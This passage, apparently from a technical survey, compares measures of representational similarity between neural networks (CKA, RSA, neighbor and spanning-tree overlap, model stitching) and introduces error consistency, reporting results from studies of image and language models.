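CKA is high because both models put a wide gap between the first three inputs and the last three. The squared distances of A's activations from their average add up to about 15,009, and the gap accounts for 15,000 of that. The arrangement within each group, which alone determines the nearest neighbors, accounts for the other 9.

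The opposite conflict can also occur. If one model places five inputs at (0, 1, 3, 7, 12) and another places them at (0, 1, 3, 7, 1000), every input has the same nearest neighbor in both, so the neighbor overlap at k = 1 is 1. CKA is only 0.71 because the last input dominates the variance in the second model.

Rankings give a third result because representational similarity analysis (RSA) with a rank correlation compares the order of the distances in each model, not their sizes.

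| Measure | Six-input example | Five-input example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| RSA with rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 2 | 1 | 0.9 |

CKA is higher for the models in the six-input example, but rank correlation is higher for those in the five-input example. Neighbor overlap can be higher in either example, depending on k.

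### Separating scale from distance

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge in their local neighborhoods, because calibration removed most of the trend in CKA but not the trend in neighbor overlap. But CKA compares all pairs of inputs and takes into account how far apart they are, while neighbor overlap considers only which inputs are nearest. The difference in scale or the difference in the use of distances could explain the result.

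*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates the two with a two-by-two design:

| | Which inputs are linked | Which inputs are linked, and how far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | neighbor overlap | neighbor overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | spanning-tree overlap | spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |

A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links whose total length is as small as possible. To build one, a researcher goes through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and links each pair that isn't already connected through other inputs. Spanning-tree overlap is the number of links two models' trees share, divided by n − 1. Its chance level is 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

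In the six-input example, model A's tree has the links p–q, q–r, r–s, s–t and t–u. Model B's tree has p–r, q–r, q–s, s–u and t–u. The two trees share two of their five links, q–r and t–u, so the overlap is 0.4, compared with a chance level of 0.33. In the five-input example, both trees link each input to the next one along the line, so the overlap is 1.

The researchers call the tree global because it has to connect every input. In the six-input example, links to the one or two nearest neighbors never cross the gap between the groups, but each tree must have one link that does. Even so, the overlap between the trees may capture little of the overall layout. Both models have the same two groups at the same distance, but A's tree crosses the gap from r to s and B's crosses it from q to s, so the crossing doesn't count as shared.

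To add distances, the researchers first divide each model's distances by their 90th percentile, so that a difference in overall size doesn't matter. They then give every link that the two models share a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, and τ is the tolerance. If a link is 10 percent longer in one model than in the other, its weight is 0.91 with τ = 1, 0.39 with τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 with τ = 0.01. With a very large τ, every shared link has a weight of 1 and distances no longer matter.

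They applied all four measures to the 204 pairs of image and language models that Gröger and colleagues used, with the same 1,024 captioned images and the same kind of calibration. Without a distance requirement, all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both neighbor overlap and tree overlap. The two measures ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

Requiring agreement on distance lowered the scores by nearly the same proportion at both scales. Neighbor overlap kept 86 percent of its original value on average with τ = 1, 39 percent with τ = 0.1 and 6 percent with τ = 0.01. For trees, the figures were 83, 35 and 5 percent. τ = 0.01 is an extremely strict standard, under which even a 1 percent difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.37. If the lengths of shared links typically differed by 15 to 20 percent, the scores would fall by about as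 much as they did.

The researchers acknowledge that a stricter tolerance has to lower the scores, so they also tested whether larger models still scored higher. They computed rank correlations between score and model size within each family of models and averaged them:

| Models that vary in size | Links | No distance requirement | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
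| Language | neighbors | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language | tree | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Image | neighbors | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Image | tree | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

All four trends weakened significantly between τ = 1 and τ = 0.0001, but the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, is poor evidence. Neighbor overlap keeps only 0.08 percent of its value there, equivalent to roughly one perfectly matching link among the 10,240 that join the inputs to their ten nearest neighbors. A score that depends on so few matches would lose its correlation with almost anything.

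The results with τ = 0.1 are more informative. The trend with language-model size falls by more than half for neighbors and by half for trees, but the trend with image-model size hardly falls for neighbors and falls only moderately for trees. So larger language models agree with image models on more of the links, but much less consistently on their lengths. Larger image models still do better on both.

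The pattern was similar when the researchers used cosine similarity instead of distance, when they estimated distances along the curved surface on which the representations seem to lie, and when they compared video models with language models. They conclude that the important distinction is between links and distances, and that scale matters mainly under strict tolerances. Their design supports this for the links it examines, but it compares distances only for links that both models share. Most links in a spanning tree are short, so even the global version provides little evidence about whether two models agree on the distances between unrelated inputs, which heavily affect CKA.

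### How much of a spanning tree is nearest neighbors

Shi and colleagues question whether tree overlap is a global measure. They point out that the tree always contains each input's link to its nearest neighbor. The procedure considers that link before any other link to the same input, so the input is still unconnected and the link must be added. At least half of the links in any tree are therefore nearest-neighbor links. The rest are bridges, which join groups that the nearest-neighbor links leave separate. In the six-input example, each tree has four nearest-neighbor links and one bridge.

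In 136 pairs of image and language models, most of the links that two trees shared were nearest-neighbor links. The median share was 87.5 percent halfway through the models and 88.9 percent at the last layer. Tree overlap was also close to neighbor overlap with k = 1. With 2,047 inputs, tree overlap was typically 1.20 times as high as neighbor overlap halfway through the models and 1.32 times as high at the last layer.

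Nearest-neighbor links make up 84 to 85 percent of each model's whole tree, so the 88 percent means that bridges were only somewhat less likely to be shared than other links. Bridge overlap was also above chance in 93 percent of pairs halfway through the models and in all pairs at the last layer. Image and language models therefore share some structure beyond nearest neighbors.

It's still unclear whether that structure grows with model size. For BLOOMZ, the trend in bridge overlap at the last layer was 0.57, which wasn't statistically significant. The rise in tree overlap could therefore come entirely from the nearest-neighbor links, in which case it would add little to the trend Huh and colleagues had already found.

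### Ordering the measures from weak to strong

Shi and colleagues go on to organize the measures by what two models must have in common to get a perfect score. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the stronger one must also meet the weaker one. For exact agreement, and when no two distances in a model are equal, most of the criteria form a chain:

| What must match, from strongest to weakest | A measure that depends on it | A change that makes no difference |
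|---|---|---|
| All distances, up to one common factor | linear CKA | doubling every distance |
| All squared distances, up to a common factor and an added constant | RSA with ordinary correlation of squared distances | adding 1 to every squared distance |
| The order of all distances | RSA with rank correlation | squaring every distance |
| Each input's ranking of the others by distance | triplet similarity index | shrinking one of two distant clusters |
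| Each input's set of k nearest neighbors | neighbor overlap | reordering inputs within the set |

The order of all distances determines the spanning tree, but two models can have the same tree and different neighbor sets, or the same neighbor sets and different trees. Agreement on the distances themselves, as in the idealized argument for the Platonic hypothesis, is a stronger condition than any in the table.

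A CKA of exactly 1 guarantees a neighbor overlap of 1, but the six-input example shows that a CKA of 0.999 does not. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the tolerance as part of each criterion. A loose requirement on distances can be easier to meet than a strict one on neighbors, so high scores on a strong measure don't make the weaker ones redundant.

Going the other way, two models can agree perfectly on the order of all distances and still have a low CKA. Suppose a model's representations have length 1, so that the squared distance s between two inputs is between 0 and 4. Shi and colleagues replace each squared distance with

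2 − 2e^(−βs/2)

and prove that some arrangement of the inputs has exactly these distances. The formula always gives a larger result for a larger s, so the order of distances doesn't change. Neighbor overlap, tree overlap and RSA with rank correlation are all 1, whatever the value of β.

A large β changes the distances themselves a great deal. With β = 10, squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 become 0.79, 1.84 and 2.00, so inputs that were moderately far apart are now almost as far apart as unrelated ones. As β grows, all the distances become equal, and CKA between the original and the distorted version approaches √(D/(n − 1)), where n is the number of inputs and D is the original's effective dimension. With 1,024 inputs and ten effective dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. This is also the chance level for such a pair, because changing which inputs are matched has no effect when all of them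 are equally far apart. CKA can therefore fall to chance level for two models even when their distances are in the same order.

Real models also differ by more than a smooth distortion. Shi and colleagues calculated what happens to CKA when the distorted squared distances also contain independent random errors, and found that with many inputs

CKA ≈ CKA of the distortion alone / √(1 + σ²/ς²)

where σ is the typical size of an error and ς is the overall spread of the distorted squared distances after centering. If the errors are a tenth of the spread, they lower CKA by only half a percent.

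Small random errors can change many neighbor lists. An input's list is guaranteed to stay the same only if the gap in distance between its k-th and next nearest neighbors is more than twice the largest error, and that gap is small in a large set of inputs. Such errors can therefore change neighbor overlap a lot while barely affecting CKA, whereas distortions strongly affect CKA but not neighbor overlap.

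Shi and colleagues tested whether real image and language models put distances in the same order and differ only by a distortion. They predicted one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with a curve of any shape that never decreases. If the order were the same, the curve would remove all the error left by the line. But at the median, the curve explained only a further 0.04 percent of the discrepancy halfway through the models and 0.12 percent at the last layer. The improvement was below 10 percent in all 136 pairs.

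These models order the inputs differently. This weakens one possible explanation for why CKA and neighbor overlap give conflicting results, which is that the models arrange inputs in the same order but on different scales.

### The same relations learned with different objectives

In theory, two training objectives can produce a pure distortion of this kind. In contrastive learning, a model is trained to place related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, closer together than unrelated ones. Shi and colleagues compared two contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in a simplified setting with a finite set of inputs. In this setting, the probability that two inputs form a related pair depends on their true similarity K through exp(K/t), where t is a fixed number called the temperature.

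They prove that, with enough data, a learner trained with InfoNCE recovers K itself. A learner trained with the spectral loss recovers exp((K − 1)/t), whose distances are the distorted ones above with β = 1/t. The two learners therefore converge to the same ordering of distances, and so to the same neighbor lists and spanning trees, but the CKA between them stays below 1 however much data they have. Two learners with the same objective also converge to the same distances.

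The result required a lot of data even in simulations of this setting. The researchers took eight inputs and checked whether both learners in a pair ranked all the distances between those inputs in the same order. None of the 96 pairs did with up to 270 million training examples, but 94 did with 17 billion. The distances themselves still differed between learners.

The theorem's prediction failed for real networks. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two objectives on 500,000 pictures, and in all 64 pairs even the neighbors of the inputs differed between the two networks. A fitted curve removed only 15 percent of the error left by a straight line, while the theorem predicts that it would remove all of it. So training with different objectives can make distances and rankings give different verdicts in a simple model, but there is no evidence yet that it explains the differences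 between trained networks.

Even when two models are trained on the same objective, they may agree by one measure and disagree by another. Shi and colleagues show this with linear autoencoders, which compress each input with one linear map and reconstruct it with another. The second map can undo any invertible change to the compressed representation, so successful reconstruction doesn't determine the distances between inputs in that representation. Among models trained with plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs agreed closely on neighbor sets, distances or CKA, even with the largest finite training sets. The pairs did come to agree on which directions their representations spanned across the inputs, which canonical correlation analysis tests. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably by all of these measures once they had about 4,000 training examples.

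### Language models compared with each other

The trends above come from pairing language models with image models. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models with each other, from GPT-2 and other older designs to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The "scale" in the title refers to neighborhood size, not model size.

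Scores for neighbor overlap and RSA aren't directly comparable, so a researcher can't use them to decide whether models agree more locally or globally. Wu and Khosla adapted RSA to measure both kinds of agreement with one formula. They rank all the distances in each model once, then correlate the ranks only for pairs of inputs in which one is among the other's k nearest neighbors in at least one model. When k is large enough to include all the other inputs, the result is ordinary RSA with rank correlation.

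On ordinary web text, the correlation was about 0.10 when each neighborhood contained 0.5 percent of the inputs, 0.31 at 20 percent and 0.53 over all pairs. Wu and Khosla conclude that language models agree on the broad arrangement of sentences but much less on the details. Gröger and colleagues found that local agreement was the part that survived, but they examined how agreement changes as models improve, while these figures measure how much agreement there is at each scale. The two results are compatible because agreement between nearby inputs could be low and rising while broad agreement is high and steady.

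The figure of 0.10 probably understates the local agreement, because the chance level for small neighborhoods is negative. If two models were unrelated, about half of the selected pairs would be close only in the first model and the other half only in the second. A short distance in one model would tend to go with a longer one in the other, and the correlation would be around −0.6. This chance level rises to zero as k increases, so some of the rise in the measured scores would occur even if the models were unrelated.

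A second version avoids this problem by including every pair but giving more weight to those that are close in both models, so unrelated models score about zero. Wu and Khosla found the same pattern with it, which makes their conclusion more credible. But distances between close inputs vary less than distances in general, so errors of the same size would lower a local correlation more than a global one. This may explain part of the gap.

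The choice of inputs also mattered. Wu and Khosla built 150 groups of 50 sentences for each of five kinds of similarity and computed RSA within each group. For comparison, RSA was 0.48 over 150 varied sentences.

| What the sentences in a group have in common | RSA within groups |
|---|---|
| The same task or correct answer | 0.52 |
| The same meaning in different words | 0.50 |
| The same context | 0.46 |
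| The same relation between different people or things | 0.44 |
| The same grammatical form | 0.33 |

Agreement between models therefore doesn't come only from obvious differences of topic. Sentences with the same meaning needn't be close together in a model's representation, so these results are compatible with weak agreement about nearest neighbors.

In another experiment, one model's distances were between original sentences, while the other's were between original and altered sentences. Adding or removing a negation, as in changing "nobody is riding" to "a person is riding", lowered RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom or reordering the sentences in a short story hardly changed RSA.

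Wu and Khosla infer that agreement on such sentences depends largely on their words. That is plausible, but RSA over varied sentences is also poor at detecting small differences. If "the president advised the doctor" and its reversal are close together compared with sentences on other subjects, swapping them will hardly affect the ranking of distances, even if both models represent the difference in the same way. The same thing happened in the six-input example, with two groups instead of topics.

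Word order matters when the change is large enough. Paraphrasing one model's sentences lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling their words lowered it to 0.22. When both models received the same meaningless material, RSA was lower than for natural sentences but still reached 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for grammatical sentences with invented words and 0.31 for lists of invented words. An RSA of 0.3 between two language models is therefore not evidence that they represent meaning similarly.

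None of these experiments tests whether language models become more alike as they improve. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) claims that the internal states of different models become more similar as the models become more capable. As with images and captions, such a claim holds only for the measure used to support it, because rankings and neighbors can become more similar across models while CKA falls.

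In their main experiments, Gröger and colleagues fine-tuned 18 language models on 17 tasks using LoRA, a common method that takes relatively little compute. This raised average accuracy from 62 to about 75 percent. They then split the change in each layer's representations into a part that was the same for every input and a part that varied. The constant part made up 83 percent of the change, measured by squared length. Shifting every input's representation by the same amount doesn't affect the distances between them, so measures based on those distances can't detect this part of the change in the layer where it occurs.

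## Joining half of one network to half of another

Model stitching tests whether a simple map can convert one network's representation into a form that another network's later layers can use. If the stitched network performs well, the representation contains the information those layers need.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method for convolutional image networks and called the joined networks "Franken-CNNs". They define two representations as equivalent if some map turns the first into the second, at least approximately, for every image. This condition alone is too easy to meet, because if the first representation preserves the whole image, a complicated enough map could reconstruct the image and run the second network on it. They therefore limit the map to a single layer of linear filters,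 called the stitching layer.

### The stitching penalty

The network that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the later layers is the receiver. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze both trained networks, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Choose a layer in each. Keep the sender's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it.
3. Put the stitching layer between them and train it alone, usually on the receiver's own task.
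4. Measure the error of the stitched network on test examples and subtract the error of the intact receiver.

The result is the stitching penalty (or stitching loss):

penalty = error(B₂ ∘ S ∘ A₁) − error(B)

Here A₁ is the sender's early part, S is the stitching layer, B₂ is the receiver's later part and B is the intact receiver. If B misclassifies 7 percent of photographs and the stitched network misclassifies 10 percent, the penalty is 3 percentage points. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, argue that the penalty is easier to interpret than CKA, because it's hard to say what the difference between CKA scores of 0.9 and 0.8 means. Swapping the sender and receiver can change the penalty, and the penalty is negative if the sender's early layers are better than the receiver's own.

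### Why the map must be weak

Stitching needs a map between the two halves, because without one it would fail even for networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. But if the map were very flexible, stitching would nearly always succeed, because the map could learn the task itself. Bansal and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned all of the receiver's later layers instead of a single small one, they could not always tell a trained sender from a random one by the result.

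The usual compromise is a linear map, often with a constant shift. In convolutional networks the map is more restricted, because the same one applies at every position in the image. A layer with 64 channels at 32 × 32 positions has 65,536 activations, so an unrestricted linear map between two such layers would have about 4.3 billion weights. The shared map has 4,096 weights and can't move information from one part of the image to another. In Transformers, the same map applies to every token.

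To check that the map is weak enough, researchers stitch an untrained network with random weights into a trained receiver. A low penalty here would mean that the map could make up for an untrained sender. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty, especially at deeper layers. At the first layers, however, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, sometimes got high accuracy from a random sender. They suggest that the map can easily undo a few random layers. A low penalty at the start of a network is therefore weak evidence of similarity. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes using a random sender to measure how much unwanted learning the map contributes.

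The choice of map also determines which differences count. In the earlier example, a linear stitching layer could exactly reverse the swap of the dog and the truck, so the receiver would lose nothing. A map limited to rotations would leave some mismatch. With three photographs and two neurons, a linear map with a shift could match almost any two arrangements, so the penalty has to be measured on inputs that weren't used to train the map.

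### Networks that stitch well

Bansal and colleagues tested whether all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random seed, using several convolutional designs and a vision Transformer, and stitched each pair at many layers. The stitched networks had at most about 3 percentage points more error than the originals. Training the two networks on separate sets of photographs gave a similar result.

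They then compared networks trained in very different ways. The receiver was trained to classify labeled ImageNet photographs. The senders were trained on the same photographs without labels, using methods such as SimCLR and DINO, except for their final classifiers, which used labels. The penalty was at most about 5 points at any layer. In a smaller comparison on CIFAR-10, the largest penalty was 3 points, while CKA for the same pair ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers.

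One reason for the discrepancy is that a stitching layer can discard information the receiver doesn't use. If a researcher adds 1,000 neurons with random activations to a layer, CKA falls, but the stitching layer can give those neurons zero weight. However, the stitching result holds only for the task on which the researcher measures the penalty.

Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric measure such as CKA can't do. When Bansal and colleagues took early layers from a network trained on 25,000 photographs and stitched them into one trained on 10,000, the combined network was more accurate than the second network alone. Layers from wider networks improved narrower ones in the same way, but the reverse didn't work.

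Csiszárik and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in the same year. Their stitched networks nearly always came close to the receiver's accuracy, and the worst case, just after the first layer of a small residual network, reached 80 percent of it. They also stitched a trained network to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing, and then trained the map to lower the CKA between its input and output while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas the stitched activations in their ordinary experiments with residual networks had an average CKA of about 0.92 with the receiver's own. Because they deliberately lowered CKA, the experiment shows only that a low value is compatible with good stitching.

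*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* derives an upper bound on the error after stitching from the alignment of the two models' kernels. Under its assumptions, high alignment limits how large that error can be. When alignment is low, the bound is loose, and the error may be small or large.

Another result of Csiszárik and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that a good stitch finds matching representations. They initialized each map to bring the sender's activations as close as possible to the receiver's, then trained it on the task. As the stitched network's performance improved, CKA between the converted activations and the receiver's own fell.

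### The right label from the wrong activations

A map trained on the task only has to lead to the right answers, so it can produce activations that the receiver's own early layers never produce. Suppose a receiver sorts four images into animals and vehicles. Its later layers answer "animal" when the first of two activations is positive and "vehicle" when it is negative. The sender's chosen layer is near the end of its network, where a single neuron outputs 1 for every animal and −1 for every vehicle.

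| Image | Receiver's own activations | Sender's activation | After a task-trained map | After direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 3) | 1 | (50, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (1, −3) | 1 | (50, 0) | (1, 0) |
| car | (−1, 3) | −1 | (−50, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| truck | (−1, −3) | −1 | (−50, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The task-trained map collapses each class to one point, far from anything the receiver normally produces. It goes as far as 50 because the standard training objective keeps rewarding more confident answers. All four labels are correct, so the penalty is zero, even though the sender's layer no longer distinguishes cats from dogs and the receiver's layer still does.

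Direct matching instead trains the map, without labels, to bring the converted activations as close as possible to the receiver's own. In the example it also gets all four labels right, so accuracy alone still doesn't reveal the problem. The problem shows up in the remaining distance, because the squared lengths of the receiver's activations add up to 40 and the best map leaves 36 of that unexplained.

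Hernandez and colleagues found such a pattern in real networks. They trained 16 small residual networks with between 10 and 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, connecting every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. Accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer was at least as deep as the receiver's, with depth measured as a fraction of each network's length. A layer near the end of one network could replace almost any earlier layer of another. They had expected each layer to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a close neighbor. Earlier studies had missed this pattern because they mostly stitched corresponding layers.

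Hernandez and colleagues consider two explanations. Late layers may retain more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or the map may be "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic activations. To decide between these explanations, they compared the task-trained map with a map trained to match the receiver's own activations, measuring how far each map's output was from those activations. The task-trained map's output was usually farther away, but not by enough for them to draw a conclusion.

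Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, give stronger evidence for hacking. They trained ten residual networks and ten vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 and ran two tests. The first was Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, on networks with different seeds. The second checked whether each layer is most similar to itself within one network, which ought to be trivial. Guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time for the residual networks, which had 8 blocks, and 8.3 percent for the Transformers, which had 12.

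| Measure | Same network, residual (%) | Same network, Transformer (%) | Different seeds, residual (%) | Different seeds, Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task training | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Distance left after direct matching | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
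| PWCCA | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Task-trained stitching often fails the trivial test of rating a layer as more similar to itself than to any other layer. In a Transformer, it rates some other layer as more similar about three times in four. Near ties probably account for part of this, because when almost every pair of layers stitches with nearly full accuracy, tiny differences decide the ranking. But when almost every pair gets the same score, the measure can't be used to identify which layers are alike.

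Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognize activations that the receiver wouldn't normally produce. In most cases, the detector completely separated the output of a task-trained map from the receiver's own activations. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves with a map that started as the identity. The maps were linear, so restricting stitching to simple maps doesn't prevent it from producing activations that are abnormal for the receiver.

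*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) raises a different objection. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) describes that paper's two main findings: networks trained to rely on different cues, such as color, could still be stitched together successfully, and the map could exploit a cue in the data that neither network had learned to use. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the same paper as arguing that successful stitching may largely reflect how networks cluster their inputs. Two networks that sort images into the same ten clusters are easy to join, even if they use different cues to sort them.

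### Matching activations instead of answers

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching. When it gave high accuracy, their detectors classified the converted activations as normal. They also deleted directions from a layer step by step and checked whether each measure tracked the resulting drop in a simple classifier's accuracy. Across three datasets and two types of network, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.92 for accuracy after direct matching and between 0.63 and 0.90 for CKA.

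Direct matching, by contrast, can be too strict. It treats an error in a direction that the later layers ignore the same as an equally large error in a direction that determines the answer. Csiszárik and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed at several layers after direct matching, even though task training showed that a working map existed. A low score after direct matching may therefore mean only that the map fit directions the later layers ignore at the expense of those they use.

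Stitching in both directions is another safeguard. Hernandez and colleagues found that a late layer could replace an early one, but an early layer generally couldn't replace a late one. Requiring success both ways would exclude those pairs, but not two late layers that used different cues to sort the images into classes.

### Inputs that the sender can't tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues designed their method for that case. Suppose a sender recognizes fire engines and frogs only by color, and a receiver recognizes them only by shape. On ordinary photographs, where fire engines are red and frogs are green, a map from the sender's "red" to the receiver's "fire engine" works perfectly. The two networks differ on a red frog, which the sender represents as a fire engine and the receiver as a frog.

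Their method, invariance-aware stitching, generates such inputs automatically. For each training image, it starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the sender's chosen layer gives almost the same activations as for the original. It then trains the map on these generated images, using the receiver's response to each one as the target, and tests the stitched network on ordinary photographs. The map learns the usual conversion if the receiver also responds to a generated image as it does to the original. Otherwise, the map learns the wrong conversion and the stitched network fails the test.

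One experiment stitched each of four senders into the same receiver, a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The first sender was the receiver itself, the second was trained from a different seed, and the third was trained mainly without labels. The fourth was trained on photographs with an added pixel whose color indicated the class, and it performed barely better than chance without that pixel. The score was the probability that the stitched network and the intact receiver gave the same answer.

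With ordinary stitching, all four senders scored highly at the deep layers, including the one that relied on the pixel. Direct matching didn't prevent this. With invariance-aware stitching, the pixel-reading sender soon fell to chance, and the other senders' scores fell more the more their training differed from the receiver's.

In a second experiment, the researchers added the pixels only when they trained and tested the map, so neither network had learned to use them. Every kind of ordinary stitching, including direct matching, exploited the pixels to some extent, but invariance-aware stitching mostly didn't.

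Balogh and Jelasity had earlier found that ordinary networks were functionally similar to robust ones, which developers train to resist small malicious changes to an image. But invariance-aware stitching revealed differences between the two kinds, and pairs of robust networks were more similar than any other combination.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The generated images start as noise, and two networks might respond differently to them while processing every real photograph similarly. To check that the images weren't at fault, Athanasiadis and colleagues also trained maps on them with the correct labels as targets, and those maps worked about as well as ordinary ones. This confirms that the images contain what the sender needs, but it doesn't show that differences in how the networks respond to them matter in practice. The researchers acknowledge that there is no true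 value of functional similarity to check their scores against.

### Language models and large vision models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined a small and a large language model from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They used direct matching, partly because training on the task would have taken more compute. They trained a map from the small model to the large one and a map back at the same time, with a penalty that encouraged each to undo the other. The table gives the average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

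| Models | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million weights | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2, 2 and 9 billion weights | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals, which is fair for the small GPT-2 model stitched into the medium one. That combination predicts about as well as the small model alone. The other five combinations predict worse than either of their parts. When the small Gemma model is stitched into the large one, the loss is 0.92 higher than the large model's, so the stitched model typically gives the correct token about 40 percent of the probability that the intact large model does. Converting activations to the other model's space and back barely worsened the small models'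 predictions, but that test doesn't use the second model's layers, and the maps were trained to undo each other.

The maps were more useful for moving tools between models. A probe is a simple classifier that detects some property of the text from a model's activations. Probes trained on the smaller Pythia model and applied to converted activations from the larger one were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model directly. Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behavior. Vectors that made one Gemma model answer in a particular language worked well in the other Gemma model for some languages and poorly for others. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Transferred autoencoders needed further training in the larger model, but starting from them reduced the computation needed to reach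 high accuracy by 30 to 50 percent.

A probe or steering vector needs the conversion to preserve only one direction, whereas stitching requires the receiving model to continue its whole computation from converted activations. This may be why probes and steering vectors transfer better than computation does. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a failed attempt to pass useful activations between Pythia models on a multi-step reasoning task. It notes that even substitute activations from the same model must be close to those they replace, and that activations converted from another model are much farther away.

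Chen and colleagues tested only models from one family with the same tokenizer, and each map joined a single pair of layers. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) combines several layers of one model to predict those of another, in proportions that depend on the input. On four datasets, its map transferred a probe for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and a steering method better than the alternatives tested. But this map is far more flexible than a linear one, so its success is weaker evidence that the two models were already similar.

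Mai and colleagues extended stitching to large vision models that differ in training data and objective. They joined DINOv2, trained on images alone, to SigLIP 2, trained on images and text, and tested the result on fMoW, a difficult image-classification dataset. Both models have 24 layers. The stitching layer was a small network with one nonlinear step.

| How they trained the map | DINOv2 into SigLIP 2, layer 2 (%) | DINOv2 into SigLIP 2, layer 22 (%) | SigLIP 2 into DINOv2, layer 2 (%) | SigLIP 2 into DINOv2, layer 22 (%) |
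|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the task only | 25.1 | 68.6 | 38.7 | 70.1 |
| Matching at the stitch, then on the task | 33.1 | 70.3 | 35.8 | 72.1 |
| Matching the receiver's final layer, then on the task | 51.7 | 71.8 | 53.8 | 72.2 |

A simple classifier on the intact models reached 46.7 percent for DINOv2 and 53.5 percent for SigLIP 2. Training the map on the task at layer 2 therefore made the models look incompatible, although a map of the same kind could join them with little loss. Mai and colleagues attribute the failure to the many frozen layers between the map and the answer, which make the map hard to train. Training the map to match the receiver's final features solved this, but matching features at the stitch didn't, because the later layers amplified small errors.

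These results qualify Balogh and Jelasity's suggestion that task-trained stitching can still provide evidence that two networks are *not* similar. A high penalty may instead mean that training failed to find a good map.

At layer 22, the stitched networks did much better than either intact model, but the map had been trained on the task and could have improved accuracy by itself. As a control, Mai and colleagues put the same kind of map between two parts of a single model and trained it in the same way. The networks stitched from two models beat these controls at every position tested. Mai and colleagues conclude that the two models have complementary strengths, so in this case successful stitching is evidence that the models are both compatible and different.

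## Whether two classifiers fail on the same inputs

Two accurate models agree often even if they have little in common. If each is right on 95 percent of inputs, they agree on at least 90 percent, even if they never fail on the same input. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, which measures whether two models fail on the same inputs more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

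### From raw agreement to kappa

The researcher marks every answer as right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, the same correction as for the filters, applied to these marks:

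κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two models each classify 90 of 100 images correctly and share 5 of their 10 errors:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 85 | 5 |
| First model wrong | 5 | 5 |

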